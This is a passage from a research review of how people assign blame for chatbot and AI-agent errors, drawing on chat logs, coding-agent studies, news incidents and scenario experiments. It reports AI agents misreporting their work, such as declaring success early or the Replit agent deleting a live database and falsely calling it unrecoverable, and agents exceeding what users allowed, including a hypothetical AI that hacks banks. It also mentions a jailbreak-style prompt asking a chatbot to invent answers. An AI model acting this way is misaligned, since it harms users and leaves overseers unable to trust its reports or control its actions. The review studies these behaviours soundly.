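Users also test the chatbot with questions they already have the answers to. One user was looking for ancient Greek texts about Olympic athletes receiving laurels. The chatbot quoted a passage and linked to a page that contained a different text. The user opened the page and reported that the quotation wasn't there, but the chatbot repeated it. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which was on the page they had opened. The chatbot produced a longer version of the false quotation, and the user left without replying. This user seems to have been deciding whether to rely on the chatbot at all.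 Someone who concludes that a tool doesn't work can stop using it without blaming it.

In a third kind of response, the user suggests a reason for the error and asks the chatbot to confirm it. The user who had asked about Perdix then asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided". The user politely disagreed, pointing out that AI is well known for hallucinating. So the user expected the chatbot to explain the error, but did not accept its explanation.

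Another user suggested a more damaging reason for an error, that the chatbot had made up its answer. The user wanted to get around the restrictions on an iPad, and had begun with a long prompt telling the chatbot to play an uncensored character and make up any answers it did not know. The chatbot later gave links for downloading Python, a programming language, but none of them worked. The user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot said they were and apologised for misleading the user, who replied, "Dick move dude".

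In the Path Model's terms, that confession moved the error from the unintentional branch to the intentional one. It also turned a lapse of ability into a lapse of integrity, which is harder to forgive. But the user's only evidence of deceit was the chatbot's agreement with the accusation. The user had also told the chatbot to make things up, which partly caused the false links. Blaming only the chatbot fits the self-serving bias, although the prompt was one people shared online, and the user may not have read it closely.

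Finally, some users complain. One user who needed software for an Acer laptop received three dead links in a row. The user first replied, "I think that link is wrong," and then suggested trying Acer's Japanese website. After the third dead link, the user stopped asking for a working one and wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister."

### The chatbot as a "socioinstrument"

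Erdal proposes the word "socioinstrument" for something that users treat as an imperfect tool but still expect to answer for what it does. The laptop complaint is the clearest example, because it combines "a robot", a thing one owns, with "mister", a person one can reproach. Earlier research by Pelikan and co-authors found that a family treated a toy robot as an agent at one moment and an object at the next. Erdal argues that some chatbot users do both at once. The user who asked about Perdix knew that AI systems produce false statements, but still asked one of them why it had done so.

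This adds something to the claim that people subconsciously apply social rules to computers. These users knew what they were talking to. People also swear at printers, but a chatbot answers, usually with an apology, which gives them a reason to continue. However, this idea is an interpretation of a few excerpts. Erdal could not ask the users what they meant, and "Mister" could have been a joke.

None of the users in these excerpts mentions OpenAI, the developer, or the Allen Institute, the deployer. That does not conflict with the surveys in which most people blame a company. Shi and colleagues heard about the company because they asked, whereas someone who wants a working link has nothing to gain by discussing corporate responsibility with a chatbot, whatever they privately believe.

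Users who leave are even harder to study. The person asking about the court case abandoned the first conversation after two wrong answers, without complaining. On its own, the conversation would seem to have ended normally. Erdal recognised the frustration only because someone at the same internet address made the same request in a new conversation 29 seconds later. Other users may have gone to a search engine or stopped using chatbots.

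### Users who blame themselves for the chatbot's mistake

All of these users knew that the chatbot was wrong. When a user does not notice an error, the conversation may contain no sign of it, so researchers have to watch people at work. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) observed 16 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants shared their screens and thought aloud while they used a chatbot for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as animating a project timeline.

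Each participant used two chatbots, both running on GPT-4. The first imitated the ChatGPT of the time, and the second could also draw on the software's documentation and suggested better prompts. Nobody completed any of the tasks. The researchers rated the first chatbot's help as 37.5% accurate for PowerPoint and 45% for Excel, but half of the participants thought its PowerPoint help was accurate.

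Ten of the 16 participants could not match the chatbot's wrong instructions to anything on their screens, and many assumed that the fault was theirs. One thought the steps might well be correct and blamed the trouble on not being "a regular user" of Excel. The chatbot told another participant to choose a "zigzag" option from a PowerPoint menu, but PowerPoint had no such option. After looking for it, the participant asked, "Because it is AI, how can it be wrong?" Only three participants recognised that the chatbot did not always give factual information.

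Unlike a student who learns that a submitted reference is false and regrets not checking it, these participants believed that the chatbot's instructions were right, so they had reason to suspect themselves when the task still failed. They never reached the first step of the Path Model, which is noticing that the chatbot has violated a norm. Six of them considered another possible explanation, that the chatbot was describing a different version of the software. Khurana and colleagues do not report how many blamed themselves.

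As a measure of what chatbots can do, the study is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 could not see the participants' screens, and later systems make fewer mistakes of this kind and can do some of the work themselves. But the participants' reasons for blaming themselves do not depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. If anything, a user whose chatbot is usually right has more reason to suspect themselves when something fails. A log of the conversation would probably not have revealed this self-blame, because a participant who blamed their own inexperience would have typed another question, just like someone who was making good progress.

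### Developers working with coding agents

The largest recent studies are of software developers who use coding agents, which are chatbots that can also edit files and run commands. Unlike most people in the office software study, developers know their field, and faulty code often fails in a way they can see.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected the agent's actions, and a second pass to discard unsupported cases. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of that sample to be genuine. The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction (38% of episodes). In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example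 by announcing success too early.

The log shows a resolution for only 9% of the episodes, and 91% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the developer. Tang and colleagues left out cases where a developer silently rejected the agent's work or edited the code by hand, because these do not appear in the conversation.

The developers were not always blameless. In 44% of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer's wishes, Tang and colleagues traced the problem to a gap in the request. One agent had to add "pagination" to a website and built a page that scrolls forever, when the developer wanted separate pages to click through. The developers in such episodes still corrected the agent. They may have thought that it was at fault for guessing, or realised that they had been vague and simply clarified the request. The wording of a correction often fits both. (The causes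 are also among the researchers' less certain labels. The language model that assigned them matched the experts' judgement only 72% of the time.)

Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025), in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, asked 62 software engineers and researchers how they felt when a language model gave them an unexpected answer. About 55% of the emotions they described were frustration or related feelings such as anger and annoyance, and 28% were closer to sadness, including disappointment and guilt. Angry participants mostly blamed the model for its limitations, while those who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often blamed themselves for not writing the right prompt.

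This pattern need not contradict Weiner's theory, even though the engineers could control their prompts but not the model's limitations. The theory links anger to controllable causes when people judge someone else's failure. Engineers who blame their own prompts are judging themselves, so guilt is the more natural feeling. Martinez Montes and Khojah found the pattern by reading open-ended answers and did not count how many people blamed each party. They also cannot show whether the emotion led to the blame or the blame to the emotion.

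When they received an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 engineers said they changed the prompt and tried again, 12 said they gave the model feedback, and 2 did nothing. An engineer might rewrite a prompt after thinking either "I explained it badly" or "this thing needs everything spelled out", so researchers learn little about blame by counting rewritten prompts.

Developers also reply to agents that comment on other people's code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) counted 114 cases in which developers accepted an agent's feedback and 39 in which they challenged it. One developer answered a complaint about grammar with "False positive" and pointed out that the text was already right. The phrase, a technical term for a false alarm, corrects the agent without reproaching it, and any colleagues reading it can see that they can ignore the comment.

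### Blame in public posts

People who post on social media can blame anyone, and they are not trying to get a better answer out of a chatbot. In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) collected 23,789 posts from Twitter (now X) about well-known incidents, including a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber, Amazon's biased hiring algorithm and the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020. They read 1,342 of the posts and found that 563 held someone or something responsible.

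The algorithm received the largest share of these attributions (32%), followed by the government (14%), a company (13%), the surrounding system (13%), the developer (8%) and the user (6%). Many people therefore name the AI when no researcher gives them a list of answers. The algorithm's share would probably be higher for the AI incidents alone, because the sample also included posts about human drivers and university admissions scandals.

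These figures are weak evidence about chatbots, however. Few of the incidents involved one, although the sample included posts about AI-generated text and art. Most of the people posting were presumably onlookers, not users of the system. The attributions also include praise and neutral remarks; of those that expressed blame, 28% were to the algorithm. Someone who calls an algorithm biased in a short post may also be describing the cause of the harm without adding that a company should have prevented it.

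### Why a chatbot's account of its own error is weak evidence

Users who ask a chatbot what went wrong usually get a fluent answer, and that answer can affect whom they blame. When the laptop user complained, the chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", which would make Acer responsible. But the chatbot had never checked the link and had only produced an address that looked plausible. A current chatbot that can search the web might have opened the page, but the evidence would be the search record, not the chatbot's statement.

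Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability". A language model continues the conversation with text that fits. An apology and an excuse fit after a complaint, and a confession may fit after an accusation. The model can process its earlier answer, but it has no memory of why it produced it. Its explanation is new text, as open to error as the earlier answer.

A chatbot's explanation of its error depends heavily on how the user asks. Erdal cites an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly said that 9791 was not a prime number. Asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said that the number was prime. Asked again, it apologised and went back to the wrong answer. The user had only expressed doubt. Similarly, a user who suspects deceit may get a confession, and one who suspects a technical fault may get a technical excuse. Both will think they have confirmed their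 theory.

More recent models have the same weakness on a much easier question than "why did you make that mistake?" *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models disclose that a user's suggestion has changed their answer. The researchers asked a model a question and suggested an answer, then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the other four, the suggestion had evidently made the difference. They then checked whether the model had named the suggestion when told to state what its answer relied on.

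When a suggestion changed their answer, nine of eleven leading models credited it in only 1–31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, credited it in 71% and 55% of such cases, but also in 65% and 23% of the cases in which it had made no difference. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. A user whose suggestion leads to a wrong answer will therefore seldom learn this from the chatbot, and may blame the model for an error they helped to cause.

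The test covered short factual questions and measured only whether a suggestion had an effect, not why the model responded. Training may partly fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models on examples of correct disclosure, which raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. Until such training is common, a chatbot's explanation is at best a hint about where to look. The explanations in apologies, such as those studied in *Who's Sorry Now*, may also be false.

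In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database and then wrongly said that the data could not be restored. A user who relied on that account might have given up on recoverable data. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, describes how the user berated the agent and had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. Such an apology is also not reliable evidence of what caused the error, and it draws attention away from why people at Replit or on the user's side gave the agent permission to change a live database.

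The other incident involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. In August, X briefly suspended Grok's account, and Grok afterwards gave users conflicting reasons for the suspension. The reason for a suspension lies outside the model, in the platform's records and the decisions of its staff, and a model without access to these can only guess.

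A better-documented case occurred the previous month, when Grok answered a question in the first person as if it were Musk. People shared screenshots of the post, and when users asked about them, Grok replied that they were fake. According to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge had a screen recording showing that the post was real. Tenbarge objects to calling Grok a liar in the human sense, since it has no thoughts or intentions, but notes that companies design and market such products to seem human. Anyone who believed Grok would have wrongly blamed the people sharing the screenshots for faking them.

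A chatbot's promise to do better deserves the same caution as its explanation. The technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach warns, Gizmodo reports, that AI models do not learn from mistakes as humans do and may repeat them. In Weiner's terms, an apology can make a lasting cause of error sound temporary.

Developers have learned to be wary of coding agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In an earlier observational study, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers reviewed the changes after 67% of the responses in which an agent had altered code, but read over its explanations after only 31%. They may have had reasons other than wariness, such as lack of time, but checking the code is the sounder habit because developers can run code to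 test it.

Most chatbot users cannot inspect the system's code, but they can sometimes find the cause of an error in other records. In February 2025, people noticed that Grok was avoiding certain sources. xAI publishes the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation, and users who read them found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it. Babuschkin attributed it to an employee who had come from OpenAI, had not asked for approval and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Users could see what had gone wrong by reading the published instructions, but they had to rely on xAI's account of who was to blame.

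## Scenario experiments that divide blame among model, user and developer

In a scenario experiment, participants read a short story about a harmful event and judge the people and systems in it. Researchers vary the story between groups to find out which details change the judgements. Because the participants are onlookers, these experiments cannot show how people react to errors that harm them personally. However, they allow comparisons that surveys and conversation logs do not.

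Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online scenario experiments with nearly 700 people from Britain and the United States. In most of the scenarios, an AI system hacks a bank, which is very different from a chatbot giving a wrong answer. But the experiments vary who chose the harmful act, who carried it out and who else was involved, and these questions also arise when a chatbot makes an ordinary mistake.

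### An AI that hacks a bank

The user in the stories is Henry Brown, who has access to a powerful AI system that millions of people use. In the first study, Brown asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that the best way is to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The 50 participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45.

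The second study compared three versions of the story, with a little over 50 people reading each.

| Version of the story | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

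When Brown ordered the crime, participants blamed Brown much more than the AI. When the AI chose the crime, they blamed the AI more. Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy, meaning how free the AI was to decide for itself. But Brown's role also changed between these versions, from ordering a crime to making a careless request.

The version where the AI also chose the goal is a better test of autonomy. Brown only tells the AI about some political projects and a wish to raise money for a campaign. The AI works out that money would give it influence and robs the bank for its own purposes. It has far more freedom than when Brown asks for money, yet the ratings are almost identical. Participants seem to have cared about who chose the crime, but not much about what else the AI had chosen. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how autonomous participants thought the AI was, so autonomy remains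 their interpretation.

Brown still received an average of 49 for blame, which is odd because Brown had asked the AI for nothing. Participants disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some must have given Brown very little blame and others a great deal. Some may also have assumed that Brown had done something wrong because Brown appeared on the list of questions.

These results suggest that people treat an AI like the dog that bites a child in the park when it follows orders, but less so when it acts on its own. When the AI followed orders, participants rated it higher as a cause (62) than as a target of blame (47), and put most of the blame on the person who gave the order, as people do with the dog's owner. When the AI chose the crime itself, its blame rating rose to 74, close to its rating as a cause. Many participants were willing to blame the AI, although Malle and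 colleagues' theory implies that a system that cannot understand norms would receive little blame.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI made the request and Brown hacked the bank, either because the AI ordered it or because Brown chose hacking as a way to make money. Comparing these ratings with those from the second study shows how much blame a human and an AI each received for the same act.

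| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Asked the other to make money, without saying how | 50 | 26 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Chose to hack the bank after a vague request | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more in every row, by 20 to 40 points. The gap was widest for hacking on orders. A person told to rob a bank can refuse, and participants may have thought that an AI could not, or not as easily. Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier experiment by Cheung and co-authors in which both parties were human, and participants generally saw the person who carried out the act as its main cause. When an AI carried it out, they chose the person who gave the order.

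*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for teams at work. It argues that people see an AI as confined by its programming, training data and assigned role, and so shift responsibility to the humans working with it, whether or not they think the AI understands right and wrong. The rival explanation, that people blame an AI according to how much of a mind they think it has, has to be tested in other experiments.

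The size of the gap is uncertain because the two columns come from different studies. Carro and Lagnado randomly assigned people to versions within each study, but not between the second and third studies, and participants in the third were about seven years older on average. The swapped stories are also strange, because in both the AI wants money for its own political campaign. Participants may have blamed it less because they found that hard to take seriously.

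In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. The service was either a chatbot or a telephone helpline answered by a man. The chatbot or the man either calmed the patient and guided her through breathing exercises, followed a fixed script, or behaved uncaringly. Participants assigned more blame when the response was less caring, but at each level of care there was no detectable difference in blame between the chatbot and the man.

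With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, though probably not one of 40 points. The kind of wrongdoing may explain the contrast. Brown commits a serious crime, and people can blame a human for deciding to do so in a way that may not make sense for a machine. Neither Ben nor the chatbot means any harm. Participants thought Ben could have foreseen the outcome better than the chatbot when the care was scripted or uncaring, but they did not blame him more. That is a problem for the Path Model, in which foresight is part of the capacity to prevent harm.

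### What happens when the story includes a developer

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the bank-hacking AI to the scenario. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors even though safety tests had shown it could suggest ways to attack banks. In the other, the AI chooses the hacking, and the developer had not tested it adequately. Here are the average blame ratings beside those from the second study.

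| Version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking, no developer mentioned | 47 | 87 | – |
| User ordered the hacking, developer ignored its tests | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| AI chose the hacking, no developer mentioned | 74 | 50 | – |
| AI chose the hacking, developer failed to test properly | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. When the AI chose the hacking, they blamed the developer more than the AI, as one might blame a dog's owner more than the dog. When the developer was named, blame for the AI fell from 74 to 68, a difference small enough to be chance. Blame for Brown fell from 50 to 36, but only in the version where Brown had not ordered a crime.

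Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans, but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the story also changed in other ways. Brown now goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, which should increase Brown's blame if it has any effect. The new story also drops the political campaign, which may make Brown seem less suspicious. In the first study, which had neither the campaign nor the developer, Brown's blame was already down to 45. With the developer, it was only 9 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size.

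Participants rated the developer almost the same for ignoring a known danger (78) as for failing to look for one (82), but they rated its foresight higher in the first case (81) than in the second (62). Each person read only one version, so nobody compared the two. Perhaps either failure was enough for people to think the developer should have prevented the harm.

Participants who read about the developer thought the theft much more likely to have happened without Brown, the user who ordered it. They rated that likelihood at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 among those who did not read about the developer. They may have reasoned that if a company releases an AI that can attack banks, somebody will use it to attack one. Even so, Brown's blame stayed at 88, which suggests that a company's carelessness does not reduce the blame on a malicious user.

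The mental health study also found that people link a chatbot closely to its developer. In the helpline version, participants blamed an uncaring Ben far more than the founder who had trained him. In the chatbot version, they made no detectable distinction between BeBetter and the founder who had designed it, however the chatbot behaved. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". People may think a chatbot behaves as its developer made it behave, whereas an employee can ignore good training.

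In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, and they share the common worry that blaming it can shield engineers and executives. But they think such blame is a useful sign of what went wrong. For example, someone who complains that "I couldn't change what it decided" is pointing to a lack of human control that the organisation using the AI could correct.

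Carro and Lagnado's fourth study offers some evidence that people can blame both the AI and its developer. Participants gave the AI a high rating but the developer a higher one. However, the story described exactly what the developer had done wrong, which a user who has just received a false answer seldom knows. Scapegoating is a more serious worry when users can't see the company's decisions.

Companies may also dispute how much the AI decided. Killoran and Park describe a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If the bank experiments carry over here, people are likely to blame the algorithm more if they accept the families' account and the reviewers more if they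 accept UnitedHealth's, though the insurer could be at fault in either case.

### Splitting the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado's last study left out the developer and described the AI as two parts. A language model, "such as ChatGPT", interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps. An agentic tool, software that can take actions, then broke into the accounts. When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated the language model's blame at 70, the tool's at 79 and Brown's at 28. Brown's rating had been 50 in the second study, where the AI was a single system. When Brown ordered the hacking, the split made little difference, and Brown's blame was 93.

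Brown did nothing differently in the version where blame fell to 28. This story also leaves out the political campaign, but blame is still 17 points below the 45 in the first study, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over the parts, leaving less for the human, although nobody had told them to divide a fixed amount. Describing the machinery may also have made the theft seem more like the machine's doing. Under either explanation, a company could change how much people blame a user just by explaining how its product works.

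The effect on the AI itself is less clear than the paper suggests. When the AI was split into a language model and a tool, the two parts' average rating as a cause was 74, compared with 80 for the undivided AI. Carro and Lagnado report the average as 69, but that is the language model's rating alone. Participants blamed the tool somewhat more than the language model, probably because the tool took the money. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such tool, so people who want to blame some part of it can blame only the language model.

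### Why the experiments disagree

Carro and Lagnado's review describes conflicting results. In several studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the machine more than a human. In a story about farming, they blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. In Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), 321 people judged everyday decisions that a human and an AI made together, and generally gave the AI more of the responsibility. Some of these conflicts probably come from differences between the stories, and others from how researchers asked the question.

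Autonomy is one difference between the stories. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared human drivers and soldiers with people who had handed driving or military tasks to machines. Participants placed less blame on the people who had handed over the task, and as the human's part in the harm shrank, they blamed others more. This is consistent with Brown receiving less blame when the AI chose the crime.

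But a more autonomous machine does not always move blame away from its user. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* asked people to name one responsible party in stories about robot surgery that harmed a patient. When the surgeon made the decisions, 49% named the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63% named the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, answers were divided mainly between the surgeon (40%), the manufacturer (25%) and the hospital (21%). Autonomy alone does not explain these answers, because people named the surgeon less often, and the manufacturer more often, when the robot malfunctioned than when it was most autonomous.

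Who made the mistake may therefore matter more than who was in control. The clearest evidence comes from research on cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. When only one of them makes a mistake, people blame that one. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study of almost 5,000 people and reports that when both make mistakes, people blame the human more. Two experiments could thus disagree about whether people blame AI more than humans simply because only one story included a human error.

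Results also depend on whom participants can blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people judge owners and the property that acts for them, points out that asking about two parties together may prompt people to compare them. People asked about only one party might blame it more because they have no one else to blame. In the mental health study, Qiao and colleagues left the patient off the list of parties to rate because the subject was sensitive, but participants could explain their answers in their own words. When the chatbot or Ben had been caring, 24% of explanations mentioned the patient's part in what happened, compared with 4% when the chatbot or Ben had been uncaring.

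The last difference is whether blame has to add up to a fixed total. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) gave university students stories about automation failures and asked how responsible the operator, the developer and the AI were. The ratings added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that participants were not wholly rational, but such ratings may be reasonable. If a developer and a user could each have prevented a harm alone, it is reasonable to hold both fully responsible, just as two guards who both fall asleep do not each deserve only half the blame.

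Carro and Lagnado's participants did not keep to a fixed total of blame either. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, blame for the AI and Brown added up to 123. When the story included the developer, the total was 187, so most of the developer's blame was additional.

When these ratings are converted into shares, adding the developer reduces the AI's share of the blame from 60% to 37%, although its rating barely moved. Brown's share falls from 40% to 19%, and the developer gets 44%. People who have to divide 100 points may not answer in proportion to their ratings, but any points they give the developer must come from the AI or Brown. The mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also assign shares of fault, so their answers can look very different from separate ratings without contradicting them.

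Schoenherr and Thomson also suggest that people who say they trust an AI may partly mean that they trust its developer. If so, a chatbot's error could damage trust in the company's other products, and an apology from the chatbot might do little to repair that trust. They also found that judgements of responsibility and trustworthiness followed different patterns, so participants seem to have based them on different cues. A person can hold an AI mostly responsible for a failure but lose more trust in another party. Blame ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they would use the system again.

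### From hacking to ordinary wrong answers

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how AI agents had carried out a task, and found 4,367. The problems included agents that went beyond what the user had allowed, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, running on without progress was among the failures they had met most often.

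The bank story resembles one of these problems because the AI does something Brown had not authorised. An agent that deletes a file nobody asked it to touch makes the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. In such cases, people will probably blame the agent more than a user who gave a vague but innocent instruction. This is a prediction, because Mittal and colleagues did not measure blame.

Wrong answers from a chatbot differ from the hacking in the bank story. The hacking AI does the harm itself and is described as having decided to, which makes the act intentional under the Path Model. Few people think a chatbot that invents a reference meant to mislead. The invented reference also does no harm until someone relies on it, as when a student submits an essay that cites it and fails. The user has a chance to check the reference before then.

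The role-swap study is closer to the student's case in one respect, because the AI supplies words and the human acts on them. Participants gave the human, Brown, 87 or 94 for blame. But Brown knew that hacking a bank was a crime, whereas the student does not know that the reference is false. Those ratings probably apply better to people who knowingly follow bad advice than to people whom a chatbot has misled.

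The experiment most like the student's case is *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore in 2023. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version of the story, Robin writes the post by hand from information on the internet, uses a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or uses a model trained further on Robin's own past writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

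Robin received less credit for the useful post when using a standard model than when writing by hand, by 19 points in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore.) Using the standard model increased Robin's blame for the harmful post by 11 points in Britain and did not change it significantly in the United States or China. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of the credit but made little difference to blame.

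Earp and colleagues had expected this asymmetry. People give credit for effort and skill, which a chatbot can replace, but carelessness is enough for blame, and Robin was careless whichever tool produced the post. One participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The same reasoning applies to a student who submits an essay. Self-serving bias may lead the student to blame the chatbot, but that is unlikely to persuade a lecturer who thinks the student should have checked.

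Participants in this experiment could rate only Robin, which is an extreme form of the short list problem. The results don't rule out that they also blamed ChatGPT or OpenAI heavily, because blame didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Another difference is that Robin harmed readers, whereas the student mainly harms themselves, and people may be gentler with someone who has already suffered for a mistake.

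There is some evidence that people hold an AI partly responsible even when it only gives advice. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a comparison of two car warning systems, one with AI and one without. Participants said both were mere tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when the system used AI. People may therefore partly blame a chatbot's model for a wrong answer, even when a person chose to rely on it.

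It is less clear how much people blame a user for not checking. Brown left the AI unsupervised, and the developer in the story argued that users should watch it continuously, but Brown's blame rating was only 36. Robin's carelessness, however, was enough to keep blame from falling. The results probably differ because Robin put their name to the result and passed it on to others, while Brown asked for something and went shopping, and because Brown's story included a negligent developer whom participants could blame.

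The interviews about false references are consistent with this. Few of Shi and colleagues' participants held the user responsible, but that user had only received the references and not yet used them. More participants might have blamed the user if the user had submitted an essay citing them. None of these experiments kept the wrong answer the same and varied only what the user did with it, so the effect of passing on an error on blame is still untested.

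## Experiments on whether users blame themselves

Participants who read about Henry Brown and the hacked bank had nothing to lose by blaming Brown, but when users fail at a task with a chatbot, they may be at fault themselves if the machine is not. The self-serving bias predicts that they will blame the machine. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008) explain in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* that the bias has both motivational and cognitive causes, which often work together. People want to think well of themselves, but someone who expected to succeed may also sincerely look for an outside cause when they fail.

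Researchers have found self-serving bias with some machines. In *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction*, 63 people tried to reproduce a movement that a robot had taught them. The robot then gave them a randomly assigned good, neutral or bad evaluation. Participants tended to dismiss a bad evaluation and blame the robot, but took the credit for a good one. In *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users*, students who read stories about self-service machines similarly gave more internal, lasting and controllable causes for success than for failure.

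The bias was weaker in other experiments, and in some, people accepted responsibility for mistakes they had no clear reason to think were theirs.

### Similarity, self-disclosure and control

Clifford Nass, who helped develop the Computers Are Social Actors thesis, worked with Youngme Moon on one of the earliest experiments. In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) asked when people blame a computer for a failure and credit it with a success. Their 80 participants worked with a computer whose personality was similar to or different from their own. The outcome was good or bad, and participants had more or less control over it. These three factors gave eight groups of ten.

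After a failure, participants whose computer was similar to them blamed it less, and themselves more, than participants with a dissimilar one. After a success, they gave the computer more of the credit and took less themselves. People might treat friends similarly. Moon and Nass compared one group with another, so participants with a similar computer could still have shown a self-serving bias, only a weaker one.

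Participants with more control attributed both good and bad outcomes more to themselves, so the effect of control was not self-serving. It was reasonable, since a person with more control usually has more influence on the result. Chatbot users seem to have a lot of control because they write every prompt. This may be why some of the software engineers in Martinez Montes and Khojah's study felt guilty about their prompts when a model gave an unexpected answer.

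In *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), Moon reported that self-disclosure, or telling the computer personal things about oneself, also weakens the self-serving bias. If this is true of chatbots, people who confide in one may be slow to blame it when it misleads them.

Programs that act on the user's behalf leave the user with less control. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) found that the more autonomous such a program was, the more its users showed the self-serving bias. This fits the result on control, because a user who hands over a task contributes less to the outcome and can more easily blame the program.

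### A treasure hunt with a phone app

*Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022) tested whether the bias still holds when a machine is more of a teammate than a tool. The researchers sent 31 university students to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible with the help of a phone app, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. When the students returned, the researchers gave them false rankings at random, telling some that they had come first out of 74 treasure hunters and others that they had come 68th.

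The bias did not appear overall. Losers and winners did not differ significantly in how much they attributed the outcome to the app or to themselves, although the difference in self-attribution was close to significant (p = .06). With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The students' sociability, meaning how much they sought other people's company, made more of a difference. Less sociable students felt more in control of the game when they had won than when they had lost, as the bias predicts. But they also thought the app had acted less deliberately when they had lost, whereas the bias predicts that they would blame it. Jia and colleagues suggest that these students saw the teamwork as dysfunctional and played down both their own part and the app's. Among more sociable students, winning or losing made little difference to these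 judgements.

The experiment is poor evidence that the bias disappears with more capable machines. Students rated whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they themselves had control over the game, and neither rating really measures blame. Someone can blame a navigation app for a wrong turn without believing that it meant to send them the wrong way. Losing the game also had almost no consequences for the students, and Jia and colleagues point out that people have less reason to play down their own fault in a game than after a car crash.

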